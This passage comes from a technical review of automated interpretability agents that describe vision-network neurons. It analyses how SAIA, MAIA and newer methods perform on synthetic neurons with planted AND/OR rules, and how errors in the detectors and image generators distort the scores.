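In the forced-choice test at α = 0.9, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over those of the three comparison methods in 59%, 60% and 62% of comparisons. It chose SAIA's description less often at α = 0.5.

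These smaller margins aren't comparable with MAIA's 73% against MILAN, because the two tests used different units, different judges, and probably different versions of the one-pass method. The MAIA test used the original MILAN from 2022. Li and colleagues call their version "Milan-style" and describe it only as a method that works from exemplars without running experiments.

A 60% win rate can also result from a larger difference on a minority of the models. Suppose both methods describe 80% of the models equally well, so GPT-4 splits its choices evenly there, and SAIA is clearly better on the other 20%. SAIA then wins 40% plus 20%, or 60%. The rate would be the same if the two methods were equally wrong on some of the 80%.

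The reported margins of ±0.02 to ±0.03 are about what 1,300 independent judgments (ten for each of 130 models) would give. If GPT-4 always gave the same answer about a given pair, there would be only 130 independent results, and the interval for the lowest rate would run from 0.50 to 0.67. SAIA's advantage in this test is probably real but may be slight. The steady gains in predictiveness are stronger evidence that reflection helps, although that score resembles SAIA's self-evaluation.

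The one-pass labeller wins around 40% of its comparisons with SAIA. A planted preference often shows up in the exemplars. If a bird detector strongly prefers beaches, most of its top pictures will show birds on beaches, so a method that runs no experiments may still guess the rule. In FIND, the inputs provided were also enough to identify single concepts.

Li and colleagues also compare attribute types, but only with SAIA's self-evaluation scores. These rose over ten rounds for gender, age, colour, setting and the object's state. At α = 0.9 they levelled off early, while at α = 0.5 they started lower, fluctuated more in the first rounds and took longer to settle. Because the self-evaluation doesn't use the planted rule, the scores can't show whether SAIA recovers colours more often than settings, for example.

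### Reversed stereotypes

SAIA's descriptions were less predictive for the 30 reversed demographic models, such as the apron detector that prefers men, than for the 30 that follow the stereotype. But scores improved with further rounds in both groups and at both strengths.

An agent that kept repeating the stereotype would keep scoring well below 0.5, so for SAIA to improve, its later rounds must have corrected at least some errors or made some vague descriptions more exact.

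Li and colleagues conclude that SAIA successfully identifies reversed preferences. The curves support this in general, but they don't show how many of the 30 models SAIA got right. A direct count would be especially useful because gender and age each have only two possible answers. For each model, SAIA either named the planted group, named the opposite one, or missed the demographic attribute altogether. The two errors have different implications for an auditor, who would report a bias the model doesn't have in the first case and overlook its real bias in the second.

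### Two planted attributes

For the ten models with two attributes, Li and colleagues do count what the agents named. Each row of the table covers five models. The second-to-last column gives the number of planted attributes the agent named, out of ten, and the last column gives an exact 95% interval for the share of models where the agent named both.

| Rule and agent | Neither named | One named | Both named | Attributes named, out of 10 | Interval for "both" |
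|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 28% to 99% |
| AND, MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% to 52% |
| OR, SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1% to 72% |
| OR, MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% to 52% |

On AND detectors, the MAIA-style agent usually found one attribute and stopped. For example, it might report that a detector prefers red buses when the detector also requires a city setting. SAIA usually found both attributes. The two agents differ only in the reflection step, so the results on these models suggest that reflection helps most when the first answer is partly right.

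Both agents did badly on OR neurons. They missed the second attribute, and in three of the five models they also missed the first, so the low count of complete answers is only partly due to agents stopping after they found one attribute.

SAIA recovered OR selectivity in one of five models, or in two if a lenient judge accepted its answer about park benches in natural settings as naming both wood and beach.

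Five models per rule are too few to firmly establish that AND is easier than OR. The intervals for SAIA, 28% to 99% for AND and 1% to 72% for OR, overlap over most of their range. The design allows a somewhat better comparison, because the same five combinations of object and attributes appear under both rules. Suppose the one OR model that SAIA solved uses a combination that it also solved with AND. Then it solved three combinations only with AND and none only with OR, and the other two are ties. If the rules were equally hard, all three untied combinations would favour the same rule one time in four. If the solved OR model uses the remaining combination instead, SAIA solved four combinations only with AND and one only with OR, a split that is even more likely by chance.

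The evidence that SAIA beats the MAIA-style agent is slightly better but also incomplete. Under AND, SAIA named both attributes in four models where the MAIA-style agent didn't, and the reverse never happened. Two equally good agents would produce a result this one-sided one time in eight. Adding the OR models makes the count five to none, which equally good agents would produce one time in sixteen.

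Testing more models would settle both questions cheaply. If SAIA's true success rates are near 80% for AND and 20% for OR, about 15 combinations, each built with both rules, would usually be enough to show the difference. Li and colleagues estimate that a full ten-round run costs $3, so the 30 runs would cost at most $90. These runs would also show how much results vary between runs on the same model, since the published counts give only one outcome for each model and agent.

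These results don't apply directly to MAIA's compound units, where the agent isn't given the target in advance and a mask may hide the condition.

### Newer methods without a planted test

Nobody appears to have published results for a 2026 language model on either set of synthetic neurons. GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are several generations old, so the scores above may well understate what current agents can do. New methods for describing vision neurons appeared in 2026, but their main tests use trained networks.

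*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026) uses a simpler loop than MAIA's. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives a list of concepts with the average activation each one produced. The list starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, the model proposes a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average response becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the model also proposes a more general concept based on the top three, and the method returns the concept with the highest score.

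Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of six networks. They measured how reliably each neuron responded more to generated pictures of its label than to other pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LINE averaged 0.95, and the best of three earlier methods, which didn't include MAIA, averaged 0.84. For about a quarter of the neurons, the winning label came from the language model and wasn't in the starting vocabulary.

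Those scores don't show whether LINE can recover a compound rule, but its procedure suggests that it may recover only part of one. For the "dog or car" unit, with a score of 0.8 for dogs and 0.5 for cars, LINE would return "dog", because that has the higher average and a picture with both would score only 0.65. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE may explore only one direction for neurons that respond to several concepts. "Car" might still be on the list of scored concepts, and they report that using several entries from the list as the description can improve the results.

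LINE might do better on the "dog, given a leash" unit. If one of five generated dogs has a leash and the unit returns zero for the others, "dog" averages 0.16. "Dog on a leash" could average 0.8, so it would replace "dog" on the list as soon as the language model proposed it. But the model receives only concept names and scores, so it would have to propose a leash without being shown one in a picture.

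*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIEVE, a method that crops a neuron's top 20 images to the regions that activate it and groups similar crops. It names each group with concepts from a fixed list, then generates pictures of each concept and checks whether the neuron responds. On the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, 86% of the pictures generated from SIEVE's labels activated the neuron, compared with 58% for the best earlier method.

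This test favours SIEVE, because the method uses the same check to discard labels. Ji and colleagues also tested the network's final layer, where each neuron stands for one ImageNet class and the class name approximates the correct label. SIEVE's advantage disappeared there. It scored 0.4547 on one measure of similarity to the class name, against 0.4543 for the best earlier method, and 0.791 on the other, against 0.794. These neurons resemble single-concept units, so the comparison does not show whether verification would help more with compound rules.

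SIEVE's strengths would probably be the reverse of LINE's. It groups the exemplars, so it could report both dogs and cars if both appear among the top 20 images. For "dog, given a leash", cropping would remove most of the leash, and SIEVE would probably propose "dog". Its check would then show that most generated images of dogs don't activate the unit. SIEVE could therefore reject "dog", but it would have no obvious way to find the complete description. Both predictions would be easy to test on MAIA's published units.

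*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) extends the approach of FIND and MAIA to neurons in the visual system of monkeys, where researchers cannot plant a known rule. Its agents form and test hypotheses using "digital twins", computer models that imitate the recorded neurons. The hypotheses are checked with new experiments because there is no known answer to compare them with.

The agent in *AnyBottle*, which labels concepts learned by a vision model, must rate its confidence in each label from 0 to 100 and give a short reason. Neither MAIA's nor SAIA's prompt requires this. Researchers could use planted units to check whether an agent is less confident when it has found only half of a rule. This would be useful to know for real neurons, where the agent's confidence may be the only warning that a label is incomplete.

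## Why agents miss second alternatives and hidden conditions

An agent that has found half of a rule can often predict nearly every test picture correctly, so it has little reason to keep looking. How often this happens depends on whether the rule joins its two attributes with "and" or "or", and on how often the second attribute appears in pictures without being requested.

### How half of a rule scores

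Suppose an agent concludes that a bench detector prefers wooden benches, but hasn't noticed that the detector's planted rule also involves beaches. A SAIA-style test of this conclusion uses ten pictures of wooden benches, which should score high, and ten of benches in other materials, which should score low. Assume that the same share q of pictures in each group happens to show a beach, and that every score is clearly high or clearly low. Li and colleagues don't make the following calculation, but it follows from the design of their test.

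If the rule is "wooden AND beach", the ten non-wooden benches all score low, as predicted. The wooden ones score high only on a beach, so the prediction is right for a share q of them. Over both groups, the expected share of correct predictions is

(q + 1) / 2.

If the rule is "wooden OR beach", the ten wooden benches all score high, as predicted. The others score low unless they are on a beach, so the prediction is right for a share 1 − q of them, and the expected total is

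(1 + (1 − q)) / 2 = 1 − q/2.

| Share of pictures with a beach (q) | Score of "wooden benches" if the rule is AND | Score of "wooden benches" if the rule is OR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 55% |

When beaches are rare, the test reveals a missing condition but hardly penalises a missing alternative, and the reverse is true when beaches are common. These are averages, and a single test can be more misleading. At q = 0.1, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten non-wooden benches is on a beach, in which case "wooden benches" gets a perfect score under the OR rule.

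The same problem arises when SAIA compares the two groups' average scores to decide whether to stop. If Grounding DINO scores every bench at 0.8 and α is 0.9, a complete description can produce a gap of 0.72. "Wooden benches" produces a gap of 0.72q under AND and 0.72(1 − q) under OR. At q = 0.1, these gaps are 0.07 and 0.65, so SAIA would probably keep experimenting under AND and stop under OR.

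The published counts fit this pattern, although they cover few models. SAIA's reflection step helped much more under AND than under OR.

The two groups needn't contain beaches equally often. The AND score depends only on how often the second attribute appears with the first, and the OR score only on how often it appears without the first. For example, the apron detectors have rules involving women and kitchens. If an agent answers "aprons worn by women", and the image generator puts 90% of the women but only 10% of the men in kitchens, the answer scores 95% under either rule. So when two attributes usually appear together, an answer that omits one of them can score well under both AND and OR rules.

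### Conditions that ordinary pictures already meet

The AND formula also applies to MAIA's context-gated units if an agent names the concept and leaves out the condition. The MAIA set includes "suit, given a tie" and "building, given sky", whose conditions most ordinary pictures meet. The shares in this table are guesses, and the scores are what a SAIA-style test would give:

| Unit | Share of the concept's pictures that meet the condition | Expected score for the concept alone | A picture that would reveal the condition |
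|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, given a leash | 10% | 55% | almost any dog |
| Suit, given a tie | 70% | 85% | a suit with an open-necked shirt |
| Building, given sky | 95% | 97.5% | a building that fills the frame |

MAIA doesn't run such a test, so it has to detect the condition in its own experiments. If it generates five pictures of buildings, there is a 77% chance that all five show some sky and activate the unit. If one doesn't activate the unit, MAIA could reasonably attribute that to a detector error.

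Li and colleagues tested how the mix of generated pictures affects the search. They used a tie detector that prefers men and altered the prompts that SAIA sent to the image generator, replacing "a person" with "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the preference for men at every setting, but it needed more rounds when the generator produced mostly men. Li and colleagues don't report how many more. The same delay occurred without the substitution, because the generator almost always draws a man for the prompt "a person wearing a tie".

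The exemplars may explain why the delay occurred in only one direction. The detector's highest-scoring photographs presumably show men. At the 100% setting, the generated people are men too, so nearly every picture scores high and nothing SAIA varies seems to affect the score. At 0%, the generated people are women and score low, so comparing them with the exemplars suggests that gender matters.

SAIA could still get an image of a woman at the 100% setting by asking for one, since the substitution affected only the phrase "a person". Its prompt also gave it a reason to ask, by listing gender among the biases to consider. An agent would have no such hint to try buildings without sky. The experiment covers one detector and one attribute, so it's weak evidence that SAIA can find conditions it has no particular reason to suspect.

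### Early stopping and the OR models

Li and colleagues suggest that agents do badly on OR models because they stop once they have found one attribute. The calculation above shows how this could happen, but SAIA named neither attribute for three of the five OR models. Stopping early can therefore explain at most one of SAIA's four failures and two of the MAIA-style agent's five.

For the "wooden OR beach" detector, SAIA gave an answer about traditional park benches in natural settings, which suggests another explanation. Li and colleagues presume it did so because such benches are often wooden.

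A description like this can do well under an OR rule. Suppose 85% of generated park benches are wooden and 10% are on a beach, compared with 20% and 2% of other benches, and that material and setting are otherwise unrelated. The results would be:

| Planted rule | Park benches that score high | Other benches that score high | Score of "park benches" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden OR beach | 86.5% | 21.6% | 82% |
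| Wooden AND beach | 8.5% | 0.4% | 54% |

A feature that often accompanies one attribute is enough to predict most scores under OR, but it would have to accompany both under AND. With the same detector scores as before, "park benches" would produce a gap of 0.47 under OR, which might be enough for SAIA to stop, and 0.06 under AND.

SAIA may therefore still have stopped early in some of the three models, with an answer that contained neither attribute. Li and colleagues don't report whether those runs ended because a conclusion passed the self-evaluation or because SAIA had used all ten rounds, though this would be easy to check in the logs. If the runs used all ten rounds, early stopping can't explain those answers.

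The agents' instructions may also make OR rules harder to find. MAIA and SAIA are both prompted to say what the high-scoring pictures have in common. This answer matches an AND rule, but pictures that satisfy an OR rule may share neither planted attribute. For example, they might show a wooden bench in a park and a metal bench on a beach. Both scenes are outdoors, and SAIA's phrase "natural settings" covers parks and beaches, so it may have come from looking for a common feature.

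Editing one attribute at a time can also fail. Suppose SAIA starts with a photograph of a wooden bench on a beach, which scores 0.80. In the AND model, changing either the material or the setting reduces the score to 0.08, but in the OR model, neither change alone affects the score because the other attribute is still there. An agent that made the two edits separately could conclude that neither the material nor the setting matters. To avoid this mistake, it would have to change both at once, or start with a metal bench in a park and add one attribute at a time.

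This kind of editing works better when one feature drives the response. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a real neuron whose exemplars showed formal clothes, chins and necks. When MAIA edited a bow tie into a picture, the neuron's response rose. If the neuron had responded equally to necks and bow ties, adding a bow tie to a picture that already showed a neck might not have changed its response.

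An OR rule can also leave an agent with too few low scores to learn from. Suppose 20% of bus pictures show a red bus and 90% show a city, independently of each other. The "red OR city" detector then gives its full score to 92% of the pictures, compared with 18% for "red AND city", so it may seem to respond to any bus.

Finally, the self-evaluation might penalize a complete OR answer. Li and colleagues write that its low-scoring pictures contain none or only some of the attributes in the agent's conclusion. That works for AND neurons, but a picture with one of the attributes should score high for an OR neuron. If five of the ten bench pictures meant to score low showed a wooden bench or a bench on a beach, the correct description would score 75%, compared with 95% for "wooden benches" at q = 0.1. It's unclear whether this happened, because the prompt asks for pictures that should score low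 according to the conclusion, and a language model that applied the "or" correctly would leave out both attributes.

### Exemplars that show only one alternative

MAIA's disjunctive units often combine unrelated concepts, so an agent that has found one concept rarely finds the other by chance. The exemplars should help, but if a unit responds to dogs or instruments, 15 very clear pictures of dogs are enough to fill the list and leave out every instrument, however many the collection contains.

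This can happen even if Grounding DINO scores both concepts equally well. If the collection has ten times as many pictures of dogs as of instruments, the exemplars of the "dog or instrument" unit will include one or two instruments on average, and none about 24% of the time. A single trumpet among 14 dogs might also look like a detector error.

Methods that only label exemplars can't find a second concept that the exemplars don't show. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* presents one such method, which uses only the top-activating images, and acknowledges that neurons with several concepts remain a problem for it and for other methods. MAIA can generate new images to test for a second concept, such as instruments, but it has to hypothesize that concept first.

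When a neuron's exemplars do show two concepts, checking them could at least warn an agent. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) turns each exemplar into a vector that represents its content, splits the vectors into two groups with a standard clustering method, and adds up each group. The more the two sums differ in direction, the higher the neuron scores on a measure of how many meanings it has. An agent could compute this score before its first experiment, and a high score would be a reason to keep looking after it had found dogs. But if all 15 exemplars show dogs, the score would probably be low, which could make the agent more confident in an incomplete answer.

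### Settling on one high-scoring picture

MAIA sometimes narrows its answer too far after a successful experiment. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that when MAIA generates a picture that activates a neuron more than the exemplars do, it may treat that picture as representative of what the neuron does, which they call confirmation bias. In their example, MAIA generated one underwater picture with a higher activation than the exemplars, then gave an overly specific description without further tests. They don't report how often this happened, but they conclude that MAIA still needs human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and to avoid drawing conclusions from too few pictures.

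A new highest score means even less on a synthetic unit, because the activation is Grounding DINO's confidence. Suppose the exemplars of the "dog or instrument" unit score up to 0.84, and a generated picture of a dog underwater scores 0.86. The difference shows only that the detector matched this dog to the word "dog" slightly better. An agent that answered "dogs underwater" would have added an irrelevant condition and missed the instruments. MAIA is instructed to update its hypotheses only on higher activations, which could encourage this mistake.

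A few pictures of dogs on land would correct the first error, and SAIA's self-evaluation includes such pictures by design. They would score about as high as pictures of dogs underwater, so the gap between the two would be close to zero and SAIA would continue. The missing instruments would be harder to notice, since few of the test pictures would contain one.

An agent's expectations can also limit the explanations it considers. Li and colleagues think this probably explains why SAIA did worse on the reversed demographic models. However, they also found that SAIA's hypotheses were quite varied. Using CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same vector space, they measured the average similarity between pairs of hypotheses for the same model. It was 0.073, lower than the 0.094 between the planted descriptions of all 130 models, even though those descriptions involve many different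 objects.

This is some evidence against the idea that SAIA considers only a few similar explanations. But a varied list may not include the right explanation, and variety doesn't help if SAIA stops as soon as one hypothesis passes. The measurement also covers the models with one planted attribute, so it doesn't show whether SAIA looks for a second attribute.

### Searching for the second attribute

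Li and colleagues propose a hierarchical or tree-structured search that would force the agent to look for several attributes. They mention it in one sentence as future work and don't specify how it would run. One version would split the search in two after the agent finds that a bench detector prefers wood:

- Keep the benches wooden, vary everything else and look for low scores. These would reveal a missing condition.
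- Use only benches that aren't wooden, vary everything else and look for high scores. These would reveal a missing alternative.

The agent would then repeat both searches for each new attribute. This could help even if the first answer was only a feature that often appears with the planted ones. For example, if the first answer was "park benches", the second search would look for high-scoring benches outside parks and might find wooden benches in kitchens and metal ones on beaches.

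The second search would take many pictures if they were chosen at random. If 10% of non-wooden benches are on a beach, the agent needs 29 pictures of non-wooden benches for a 95% chance of seeing at least one on a beach, and if only 1% are, it needs 299. SAIA's self-evaluation uses ten pictures. For unrelated concepts such as fireworks and whiskers, the share could be even lower.

An agent could do this with less effort by using existing photographs. After finding dogs, it could remove every photograph with a dog from the collection and look at the 15 highest-scoring photographs that remain. For the "dog or instrument" unit, those should mostly show instruments. For "dog, given a leash", it could compare the exemplars with photographs of dogs that don't activate the unit. The exemplar tools in MAIA and SAIA return only the top images for the whole collection, so they would need a small extension.

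Nobody appears to have published a test of a tree-structured search on planted vision units. The closest existing method may be the agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, which proposes competing hypotheses and tests them with targeted control prompts. However, it works on language model features, and testing competing hypotheses is different from searching for several correct ones. If a disjunctive unit responds to either dogs or instruments, both hypotheses are correct, and an agent that picks one will discard half of the answer.

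The adapted MAIA prompt in *AnyBottle* describes the task as labelling one visual concept or neuron and tells the agent to stop writing code when it is confident. An agent that has found only dogs may already be confident and stop before it finds a second alternative.

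## Errors that come from the detectors and image generators

Some answers marked wrong in these tests may describe the unit correctly. The text label records what the builder wanted the unit to detect, but the unit computes Grounding DINO's response to that text, so the label is inaccurate wherever the detector makes mistakes. The image generators that agents use for their experiments also make mistakes.

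### A correct description that loses marks

The "tail" unit also fires on frayed ropes. If it returns 0.5 for tails, 0.33 for ropes and no detection for anything else, an agent that answers "animal tails and frayed ropes" describes it better than one that answers "animal tails". But judges who compare both answers with the label "tail" will nearly always prefer "animal tails".

MAIA's predictive test could reverse this result, because it uses the unit's actual activations. Suppose each description keeps its own seven pictures as its best fits, and GPT-4 counts the three rope pictures among the worst fits for "animal tails":

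| Description | Best-fitting pictures | Worst-fitting pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal tails | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Animal tails and frayed ropes | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |

If the two tests disagree on a unit, that unit is worth checking for detector errors. The published MAIA results include only overall scores, so readers can't identify such units.

Grading against the label also favours methods that explore less. A rope that scores 0.33 won't appear among the 15 top images, so a method that only labels exemplars will miss it. An agent that runs experiments might find the rope and score lower than that method for reporting it.

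### Objects that aren't in the picture

Grounding DINO is especially prone to false alarms. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) explains that detectors of this type work on the assumption that the described object exists, so they are poor at rejecting descriptions of absent objects. They also handle negated descriptions poorly. The negation in a "dog, unless there is a leash" unit therefore belongs in the unit's code, not in the detector's text.

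*Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) reports that Grounding DINO returned many boxes for phrases such as "blue mask" and "pink stain" on images that contained neither, and several for the meaningless phrase "lorem ipsum". The false boxes tended to be large and to contain most of the objects in the image. A false box would activate a MAIA unit only if it scored above 0.3.

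*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports a similar problem. Grounding DINO worked well when the object was known to be in the image, but otherwise tended to produce false positives. For one dataset, the paper instead uses OWLv2, another open-set detector, even though it would miss more objects.

In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) tested the pairing that MAIA's units use, in which Grounding DINO's boxes are passed to the original SAM. Their benchmark includes phrases that match nothing in the picture, some chosen to be easily confused with what is there. The score multiplies how well the masks match when the object is present, from 0 to 100, by the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the model's judgments of whether the object is present and the truth. The pairing scored 3.3, compared with 72.8 for people and 54.1 for SAM 3, a newer model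 that produces masks directly from a short phrase.

The MAIA units are probably much more reliable than one would expect from the score of 3.3. The full benchmark has 207,000 different phrases, many of them rare, while the MAIA set consists mostly of everyday objects that its makers checked. The score also depends on a confidence cut-off, which may differ from MAIA's 0.3. On COCO's everyday objects, the same version of Grounding DINO had an average precision of 45.7, not far behind SAM 3's 56.4.

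A training experiment in the same paper helps explain how a detector can be good at locating an object, such as a tail, but bad at recognising when it is absent, because the two skills are largely separate. When Carion and colleagues added up to 30 confusable wrong phrases per image to SAM 3's training data, the presence correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.68, but the mask score barely changed (62.4 to 62.8).

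Errors may also be concentrated in a few units. *DASH* (2025) reports that, in a check of OWLv2, most errors came from a few object categories. The detector failed to recognise some clearly visible pots and taps. If Grounding DINO behaves similarly, a handful of MAIA units could be badly wrong while most are sound, and an average error rate would not show this.

In the same check, the label "Glasses" was ambiguous. It means eyewear in one dataset, but the pictures often contain other glass objects. The SAIA benchmark includes two "glasses" detectors, one that prefers older people and one that prefers younger people. If Grounding DINO accepts tumblers as glasses, the first might respond fully to an old man holding one.

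### Colours, materials and relations

Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues (2023), in *The devil is in the fine-grained details*, measured how well detectors distinguish attributes. They gave each object a correct caption, such as "a light grey stone bench", and five wrong ones. The detector had to find the object and score the correct caption highest. Grounding DINO's average precision fell sharply as the wrong captions became more similar to the right one:

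| Wrong captions | Grounding DINO's average precision |
|---|---|
| Captions of other objects | 62.7 |
| Correct caption with three attributes changed | 30.1 |
| Two attributes changed | 27.9 |
| One attribute changed | 16.6 |

In an easier version with two wrong captions per object, Grounding DINO scored 41.0 when the captions differed only in colour, 31.2 for pattern, 30.2 for material and 25.4 for transparency.

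These results are relevant to MAIA units such as "blue", "red or purple", "stripes" and "water, given blue", but those units make coarser distinctions. Bianchi and colleagues used 29 colours, including separate light and dark shades, so some of the errors may be confusions between blue and light blue. A "blue" unit can correctly fire on light blue objects, but firing on green objects would be an error. The published scores don't separate these two cases.

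There is less evidence on relations. Bianchi and colleagues changed attributes but not relations, and Carion and colleagues restrict SAM 3 to simple noun phrases. MAIA's context-gated units avoid the problem by detecting the dog and the leash separately, so they can't require the dog to be *on* the leash. A builder could try to add that requirement by giving the detector the whole phrase, "dog on a leash", but Bianchi and colleagues found that Grounding DINO sometimes splits complex phrases in the middle when it receives several at once, so they ran it on each caption separately.

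The wording of the label can also matter. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) shows that Grounding DINO's ability to find the same objects in the same scenes varies with the prompt. Grounding DINO also missed some generated objects inserted into street photographs, even at a confidence threshold of 0.1, so it would have missed them at MAIA's stricter threshold of 0.3. The prompt in that test was the vague "object on the street", and a specific noun might have worked better. Still, agents rely on generated pictures, so a detector that misses some generated objects could make a correct hypothesis look wrong.

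### When SigLIP or FairFace decides

The SAIA benchmark counts the planted condition as met only if SigLIP or FairFace detects it. Li and colleagues don't report error rates for either model in this role, but their effect is easy to calculate.

Let m be the share of pictures with the attribute that SigLIP or FairFace misses, and f the share without it that the same model wrongly accepts. If Grounding DINO gives the object a score of O, the average scores are:

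- O × (1 − αm) for pictures with the attribute
- O × (1 − α(1 − f)) for pictures without it

The gap between them is O × α × (1 − m − f). With α = 0.9 and no errors, a bird that scores 0.8 produces a gap of 0.72. If SigLIP misses 10% of beaches and wrongly accepts 10% of other settings, the gap shrinks to 0.58, the same as for an error-free model with α = 0.72. Random errors therefore make the planted preference look weaker than its makers intended.

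Systematic errors are worse because they add a second rule to the neuron. FairFace needs a face, and Li and colleagues don't describe what their models do when no face is visible. If a missing face counts as an unmet condition, the apron detector that prefers men would give a low score to a man seen from behind. An agent could then correctly report that the detector prefers men who face the camera, but a judge might consider that description further from the planted rule than "men".

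One experiment gives a rough idea of how much error remains without these two models. When Li and colleagues set the discount to zero, so that the attribute had no effect, mean classification accuracy was above 0.73 in each of six attribute groups. Up to about a quarter of the pictures in the worst group could therefore be misclassified, and those errors must come from Grounding DINO or the test pictures. One of the six groups, "size", isn't in the final benchmark, so the figures may describe an earlier version.

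### What the existing checks measure

The manual check by Rott Shaham and colleagues guards against misses, but it can't be used to measure how often a unit fires when its concept is absent.

The predictiveness score that Li and colleagues compute for the planted description comes closer to isolating errors from the detectors and image generators. If that description predicts 18 of 20 responses correctly, something other than the agent caused the two errors. But the cause could be Grounding DINO, SigLIP or FairFace, a generated picture that didn't match its prompt, or the threshold that separates high scores from low ones. They show this score only as an average in a chart, so readers can't identify the unreliable models.

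The planted description's score is treated as an upper bound on an agent's performance, but an agent could exceed it. Suppose a unit built to respond to "aprons worn by men" responds only when the man's face is visible, as it is in eight of ten test pictures of men in aprons. The planted description correctly predicts the unit's response to those eight pictures and to all ten pictures of women, for a score of 0.9. "Aprons worn by men who face the camera" could score 1.0 because it describes what the unit actually does. An agent that beats the planted description by a clear margin on many test pictures has probably found a flaw in the unit.

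Scoring the planted description on labelled photographs as well would help find the cause of the errors. If they disappeared on the photographs, the generator would be the likely source.

### Selectivity that a detector can't express

Rott Shaham and colleagues say that Grounding DINO and SAM can't detect selectivity for edges or for visual similarities, such as the wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle tyres.

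A builder could try to imitate a neuron that responds to radial patterns with a synthetic neuron for "flower or bicycle wheel". The synthetic neuron would fire on a closed tulip, which has no radial pattern, but not on a Ferris wheel, which has one. An agent that answered "radial patterns" would therefore be wrong about the synthetic neuron, even though that answer correctly describes the real one.

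The omission matters because descriptions of real neurons seem to work worst in the early layers, where many neurons respond to simple visual patterns. The table uses the averages from MAIA's predictive test. The first number in each pair is the average activation on pictures that fit the description, and the second is the average on neutral pictures:

| Real neurons | MAIA's descriptions | Experts' descriptions |
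|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, first group of blocks | 0.78, 0.69 | 0.46, 0.64 |
| ResNet-152, last group | 7.10, 1.74 | 7.89, 1.99 |
| CLIP, first group | 2.10, 2.07 | 1.65, 2.15 |
| CLIP, last group | 4.90, 1.39 | 4.92, 1.29 |

In the first groups, MAIA's descriptions barely separate the two sets of pictures, and the experts' descriptions get the order wrong. The experts described only about a quarter of the 15 ResNet neurons and 10 CLIP neurons in these groups, so their averages are very uncertain. The neurons may have no short description, or the people and the agent may have missed one. Planted units could help tell which is true, but MAIA's set doesn't include the kind needed.

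Some synthetic neurons don't need a detector. An edge neuron can be a small filter that compares the brightness on either side of each point, and a "blue" neuron can measure how much of the image falls within a range of hues. The code would then define the correct answer exactly, without detector errors. Nobody appears to have tested an interpretability agent on such neurons. Doing so would also show whether agents look for anything other than objects.

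### When the generator draws something else

Agents also depend on image generators and editors, which don't always produce the requested image. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion often assigns attributes to the wrong part of a picture, and that InstructPix2Pix does poorly on changes that depend on where objects are in the image and on unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. They write that such failures sometimes lead MAIA to a wrong answer.

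Agents need unusual images to separate attributes, but these are the images that appear least often in the generators' training data. If a generator gets an image wrong and the agent doesn't notice, the agent will attribute the unit's response to something that isn't in the image.

To find out how much MAIA's results depend on its tools, Rott Shaham and colleagues compared three settings: exemplars only, pictures from Stable Diffusion only, and DALL-E 3 in place of Stable Diffusion. They used real neurons, specifically the quarter that human experts had also described. The table shows how much higher the average activation was on pictures that fit MAIA's descriptions than on neutral ones:

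| Network | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion only | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| DINO vision transformer | 1.85 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
| CLIP | 0.44 | 1.87 | 2.44 |

DALL-E 3 gave a clearly larger difference for two networks and a slightly smaller one for the third. DINO here is a vision model, not the detector. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA's tools may limit it more than its ability to use them does.

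That is plausible, but each network contributed only about 25 neurons to the comparison, and the results have no margins of error. It is also unclear whether MAIA kept its exemplars in the DALL-E 3 setting. If it did, part of the improvement over Stable Diffusion alone could come from them. The comparison also doesn't show how much a better generator would help on synthetic neurons, where Grounding DINO has to recognise the generated objects as well.

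Li and colleagues tested whether SAIA detects generator failures. They replaced the prompt with an empty one in half of SAIA's calls to the image generator, which then produced unrelated images. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials, either during its experiments or while reflecting on the results. It then usually ignored the bad images or took a different approach, such as editing an exemplar.

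This is encouraging, but an unrelated picture, such as a mountain lake instead of a red bus, is easy to spot, and SAIA still missed one failure in five. Subtler errors, such as a leash added to one dog or red paint on the wrong part of a bus, would be harder to catch. The biased generator in the tie experiment failed in this subtler way, which delayed SAIA but didn't stop it. Li and colleagues don't report how often SAIA's final descriptions were correct in the blanked-prompt test, or how a MAIA-style agent did, so the test doesn't show whether reflection was responsible.

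Generated pictures can also give a misleading idea of how strong a preference is. Li and colleagues used SAIA on two trained models, the image encoder of CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, and then repeated the final comparison with real photographs. Each figure is the average score with the attribute SAIA had found minus the average score without it:

| Model and concept | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
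|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The direction of the effect was the same in all five cases, which supports SAIA's findings. But the effect on real photographs ranged from about a sixth to five times the effect on generated images.

### Auditing a unit before use

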